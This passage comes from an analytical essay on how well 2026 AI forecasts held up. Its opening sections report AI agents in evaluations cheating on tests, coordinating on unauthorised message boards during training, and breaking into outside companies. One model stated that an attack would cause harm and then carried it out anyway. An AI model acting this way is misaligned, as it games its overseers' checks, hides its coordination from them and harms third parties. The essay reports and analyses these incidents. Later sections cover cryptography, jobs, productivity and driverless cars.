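Researchers had good evidence before July that agents would cheat. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, published in May, found cheating in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more. On 21 July, four days before its own incident began, AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Anthropic had also worried about agents working for long periods with network access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes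 that the company admitted such behaviour was hard to test for in a short time.

None of these warnings gave a date for an attack on an outside company, but OpenAI had its own evidence. According to an OpenAI presentation cited in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Anyone who read those messages at the time would have had about two months' warning that agents could organise. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

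The number of agents and their goal surprised even specialists. Before seeing the records, one of the three investigators had assumed that only a few agents were involved and that their goal was to steal the answers. AISI, whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour, wrote that it "did not anticipate" the extent and severity of the conduct of the agents it tested.

Human attackers were easier to forecast because officials knew what they wanted and could see that their costs were falling. The agents' final goal was also known, since OpenAI and AISI had set it. This fits Vingean uncertainty, under which an agent's goal is easier to predict than its route. But the agents' route to Hugging Face was unpredictable because it resulted from a mistake about how the test was scored, not from superior intelligence. An outsider had no reason to expect that particular mistake.

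Asking people what they intend and looking at their past conduct are reasonably good ways to predict what they will do, but both methods also failed for Mythos 5. It could say that an attack would harm someone and then carry it out every time. A forecaster who knew how one version had behaved could have been badly wrong about the next. Attempted attacks became more common with each newer OpenAI model that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, but fell from 60 per cent to 0.3 per cent between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

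The agents' ability to act on their own made it much harder to predict who would be harmed, how many agents would take part and why. But by early July there were good reasons to expect that agents with impossible tasks, plenty of time and a route to the internet would sometimes attack outsiders.

### Bad tests or a new danger

Sceptics see these incidents mainly as failures of test design and ordinary security. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on AISI's own report, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. The engineer Waseem Ahmed told IT Brief UK that the phrase "AI went rogue" misdescribes what happened, because the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given.

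There is a lot of evidence that these incidents involved predictable human mistakes, and foreseeing mistakes like misconfigured computers does not require a theory of AI agents. OpenAI gave agents impossible exercises and failed to keep the agents apart. AISI misdescribed the task in some runs, did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had no system for monitoring tests in real time. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider that risk quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's four incidents all came from tests built by one outside partner, which had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the testing company Irregular made the same mistake with OpenAI models, which then hacked a real target.

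Poor test design gave the agents an opportunity to attack outsiders, but it does not explain why models behaved so differently in the same scenarios. The models' training affected whether they attacked. AISI also found that agents sometimes attacked outsiders even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. A misconfigured test of ordinary software might leak data or crash, but the software would not invent people to pressure a stranger.

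The sceptics have a stronger case about the remedy. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the models behave, so nobody has to predict what they will do. Stricter network limits and live monitoring would have stopped much of what happened in July. These measures are harder to apply outside a test, because a company that uses an agent to deal with customers or suppliers has to let it contact them.

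### A weakness in encryption

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government before the public. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), CyberScoop took this as a strong sign that encryption would not suddenly collapse.

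A replacement already existed because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published its first "post-quantum" standards in 2024. These rely on different mathematics, and were published because a large quantum computer could break some older methods. According to the statement, the new weaknesses do not affect these standards. By preparing for quantum computers, people had therefore also prepared for this problem, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience.

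The US government had aimed to complete most of the transition to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. On 2 December 2026 it told organisations to speed up, and eight large technology companies supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

The government's announcement on 2 December had already referred to the discoveries, but people inside the two companies may have known of them for months. As with the atomic bomb, secrecy limited who could make a good forecast. Cryptographers trust many codes because years of attempts to break them have failed, and nobody has proved them unbreakable. By October AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, so outsiders could reasonably suspect that it might also find a weakness in a widely used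 code, though they had no public evidence of which code or when.

A rule devised by the mathematician Michele Mosca for quantum computers shows how much warning a change of encryption requires. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to switch to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old kind. Some secrets will be exposed if

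*x* + *y* > *z*

An attacker can copy encrypted records today and wait for a way to read them, and new encryption doesn't protect copies already made. If a hospital must keep records private for 20 years and needs five years to switch to new encryption, it therefore has to start 25 years before anyone can break the old encryption. If the switch took only one year, the hospital would still need 21 years' notice. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether the weaknesses they found could eventually let attackers read copied records.

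## Jobs and economic output

Of the five AI cases, jobs and economic output best fit the argument from gradual diffusion, because most employers take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, about as long as hospitals and banks need to replace their encryption. Americans adopted AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But four years after ChatGPT appeared, AI's effects on national employment and output were still small.

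### Users and hours

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in an August 2024 survey that nearly 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took two years to reach 20 per cent, and the personal computer took three (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The PC took about 12 years to get near 40 per cent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. At work, however, AI spread only about as fast as the PC had.

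The share using AI has since grown by about ten percentage points a year. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports a share of 54.6 per cent, and *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports 62 per cent in May 2026. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, most of whom presumably use ChatGPT. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Most people could open a free chatbot on a phone they already owned, which helped adoption.

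These figures count anyone who uses AI at all. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) notes that only about a quarter of users use AI daily, and that wide adoption is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large economic effect. So people who expect slow change prefer to count hours. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives both kinds of figure from the same survey.

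| Measure | Late 2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which AI helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough measure of how intensively people use AI. The average user used AI for about 15 per cent of working hours in 2024 and 16 per cent in 2026, so most of the growth came from new users. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers use AI, but no task has an adoption rate above 70 per cent.

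Counting hours can understate AI use too, because an AI agent that works overnight adds nothing to its user's hours, and people may not notice AI built into other software. The number of users may also be an early sign of deeper use. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users turn to AI for more of their tasks, perhaps because people have to learn to use it only once.

The survey also tests some earlier forecasts. Several groups of researchers had scored occupations by how much of their work AI could affect, judging mainly from what the technology could do. These scores were an unreliable guide to actual use, explaining between 5 and 53 per cent of the differences between occupations, depending on the method. Clerical workers used AI much less than the scores implied, possibly because of privacy rules or limited technical skills.

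### Layoffs and missing hires

Unemployment in the United States fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, but this is not strong evidence that AI has replaced few workers. The rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation, so the weak hiring is not clear evidence of AI's effects either.

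*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. The count leaves out jobs that companies quietly stopped filling. Goldman's model, which is meant to include those jobs, put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month in June.

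The count may also include layoffs that had little to do with AI. Another tally, by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. The drop must partly reflect how companies chose to explain their decisions, since AI did not become less capable in those five months. The economist Ilian Mihov, interviewed by 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, thinks many technology companies overhired during the pandemic and now use AI as an excuse for layoffs.

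AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that, since 2022, construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the industry's general trend. Lichtenberg points out that those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

The best evidence of harm concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of Americans up to June 2026. They found no widespread displacement across the economy. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. This gap had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

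A gap this large can be almost invisible in national figures. If young people in exposed occupations would normally hold 3 per cent of all jobs, a 19 per cent shortfall removes less than 0.6 per cent of jobs, and some of those people find other work. Their moves also widen the measured gap. When a graduate who can't find a programming job becomes a shop manager, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group.

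SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30 of that year, and interest rates had been rising for months, so something other than AI probably started part of the decline. The continued widening through 2026 is harder to explain without AI.

AI's effects on employment may be spreading. In August 2026, Goldman's analysts described them as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that by late October the analysts also saw effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

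### Data centres and the missing productivity

Most of AI's measured effect on output so far has come from building it rather than using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a former White House economist, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data centre construction had raised American gross domestic product (GDP) by only about 0.3 per cent, although spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Most of the equipment was imported, and imports do not add to GDP. Including the stock market boom, which encouraged people to spend more, brings the gain to about 0.6 per cent.

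These effects come from spending, and would have been much the same if the data centres had been filled with useless machines. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". He also warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses and can understate them. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a separate review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also found little effect on productivity. American productivity growth had picked up, but mostly before AI could have been responsible.

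Workers' own estimates imply a larger gain. They reported that AI saved 2.2 per cent of hours, which would have raised output by about 2.2 per cent if everyone had used that time to do more work. In July, Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. The estimates may differ because workers overestimate the time they save or take some of it as rest. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern at home. In browsing records from 2021 to 2024, people who adopted AI spent more time browsing for leisure and no more on productive tasks.

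Some businesses also lose output while they learn to use AI. Furman divides businesses into a small group, perhaps 10 per cent, that has made large gains, a majority that barely uses AI, and a third group that has hired people to work out how to use it but has not yet benefited. This third group resembles the factory owners who bought electric motors before rearranging their machines. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American executives, found that measured gains lagged behind the gains the executives perceived. Most of the gains seemed to come from new products and more customers rather than from cutting costs, which would also help explain why there have been few layoffs.

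### More code, fewer extra releases

Programmers have used AI more than almost anyone, so their work is a good place to look for what limits its effects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched those who used AI with similar developers who did not. They measured coding activity in "commits", the batches of changes that developers save to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised activity by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones.

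Much less of this work reached users. The same developers started about 50 per cent more projects and put out about 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to work that people still had to do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it worked. People's limited time for apps may explain why total use did not rise.

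The effect of such a bottleneck can be calculated. Let *a* be the share of the work in a process that AI speeds up, and *s* how many times faster that part becomes. If people spend the time they save on the rest of the process, then

new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

Coding increased by 180 per cent, so *s* is 2.8. Releases rose by 30 per cent, which fits the formula if coding was about 36 per cent of the work behind a release. If AI then made coding instantaneous, releases could rise to only about 1.56 times their original number. Further gains would have to come from speeding up the other 64 per cent of the work.

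### Forecasts and results

Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Even an optimist like Todd wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". But predicting little change over a year or two is usually safe. Optimists and sceptics both made this forecast, so its success does little to help us choose between them.

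| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| American workplaces using AI, late 2026 | 22.7% (businesses, six months earlier) | 25.0% |
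| American unemployment | 10 to 20% within one to five years (Dario Amodei, May 2025) | 4.0% after 18 months |

The first four forecasts were too low, including one that businesses made about themselves. But Todd now thinks his own forecast, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

Revenue could exceed forecasts without moving GDP because it was still small compared with the whole economy. Even if Americans had paid all of the $100 billion, it would have been about 0.3 per cent of US GDP. Revenue also includes spending by customers who are still finding out whether the product is worth it. In November 2026 an expert panel at Stanford University concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

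Company leaders' predictions about work were less accurate than their predictions about capabilities. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI agents might "materially change the output of companies" that year. Two months later Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. When Bick and colleagues surveyed programmers between August 2025 and May 2026, about a fifth said they did not use generative AI for their jobs.

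Amodei's warning about unemployment is harder to judge. Unemployment has not come close to 10 per cent, but the five years he gave do not end until 2030. He also warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. The evidence of harm is strongest for young office workers, but their employment had begun to decline before he spoke, so this part of his warning was only partly a forecast.

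Economists also disagree about the longer term. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who found in 2024 that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains", with Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for massive ones. Furman expects annual productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent, far below the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. The figures for 2026 fit all three views. Investors have already bet on large gains, and Federal Reserve (2026) staff describe a gap between the excitement in financial markets and the subdued data on jobs and output.

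### A ceiling that rises late

Economists have underestimated technologies before because their early effects were not obvious. In 1998, Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. Smith (2026) notes in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that information technology was already driving a productivity boom when Krugman made this prediction.

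The bottleneck formula is a reason to expect small early effects, even if later ones are enormous. If AI does its share of the work instantly and at negligible cost, *a*/*s* falls to zero, and output can rise to at most 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times its original level.

| Share of the work automated | Most that output can rise |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | 50 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

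Automating one more percentage point of work raises the ceiling on output by about 2 per cent when half the work is already automated, but doubles it when 98 per cent is. Two economies could therefore have identical records until AI did half of their work, and nobody could tell from those records how much further each would grow. If automation stopped at that point in one economy, its output could never more than double, but if it continued in the other, most of the growth would still be to come.

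Real figures are just as ambiguous. The share of working hours that AI saves rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent in a little over a year and a half. It will take more than a century to reach 50 per cent if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, but about 16 years if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Two data points are too few to tell which pattern is right, and new kinds of AI could change either one.

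Jobs could also disappear suddenly even if AI spreads gradually. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs argues that companies tend to automate when the economy slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk or machine operator, was stable while the economy was growing, but it dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards. In 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

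Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9 per cent of workers during the transition, assuming that it eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent. In August 2025 Goldman put the share of workers displaced at only 6 to 7 per cent, so the forecast could easily change again. His argument about timing doesn't depend on either estimate. If he is right, low unemployment in a healthy economy is weak evidence of how many jobs AI could replace, and much of the loss would come when other jobs were scarce and governments were short of money.

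### Driverless cars and the last tasks

People who expect gradual change can accept the formula and reply that the last tasks may take decades. Driverless cars are their best example. In 2005 five vehicles drove themselves around a 132-mile desert course in a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, but human drivers still made nearly all car journeys.

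Twenty-one years after the desert contest, unusual situations, rather than ordinary driving, were still holding driverless cars back. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's finding that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. But that month California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

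Driving also shows why partial automation can save so little labour. A car that can handle 99 per cent of a journey but might need help at any moment must still carry a driver, so it saves almost none of the driver's time. Nearly all of the saving comes when the car no longer needs a driver, so the change in each place can be abrupt after a long wait. So far driverless taxis have arrived one city at a time, which has let regulators notice problems and restrict the cars while there are still few of them.

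In many office tasks, unlike in driving, a person can check the result afterwards. A law firm can have AI draft its contracts long before AI can handle every contract, because a lawyer can fix a bad draft before anyone signs it. AI can therefore save time much earlier than it did in cars. But if drafting takes nine hours and checking takes one, even instant drafting can raise the firm's output at most tenfold while a lawyer still has to read every page.
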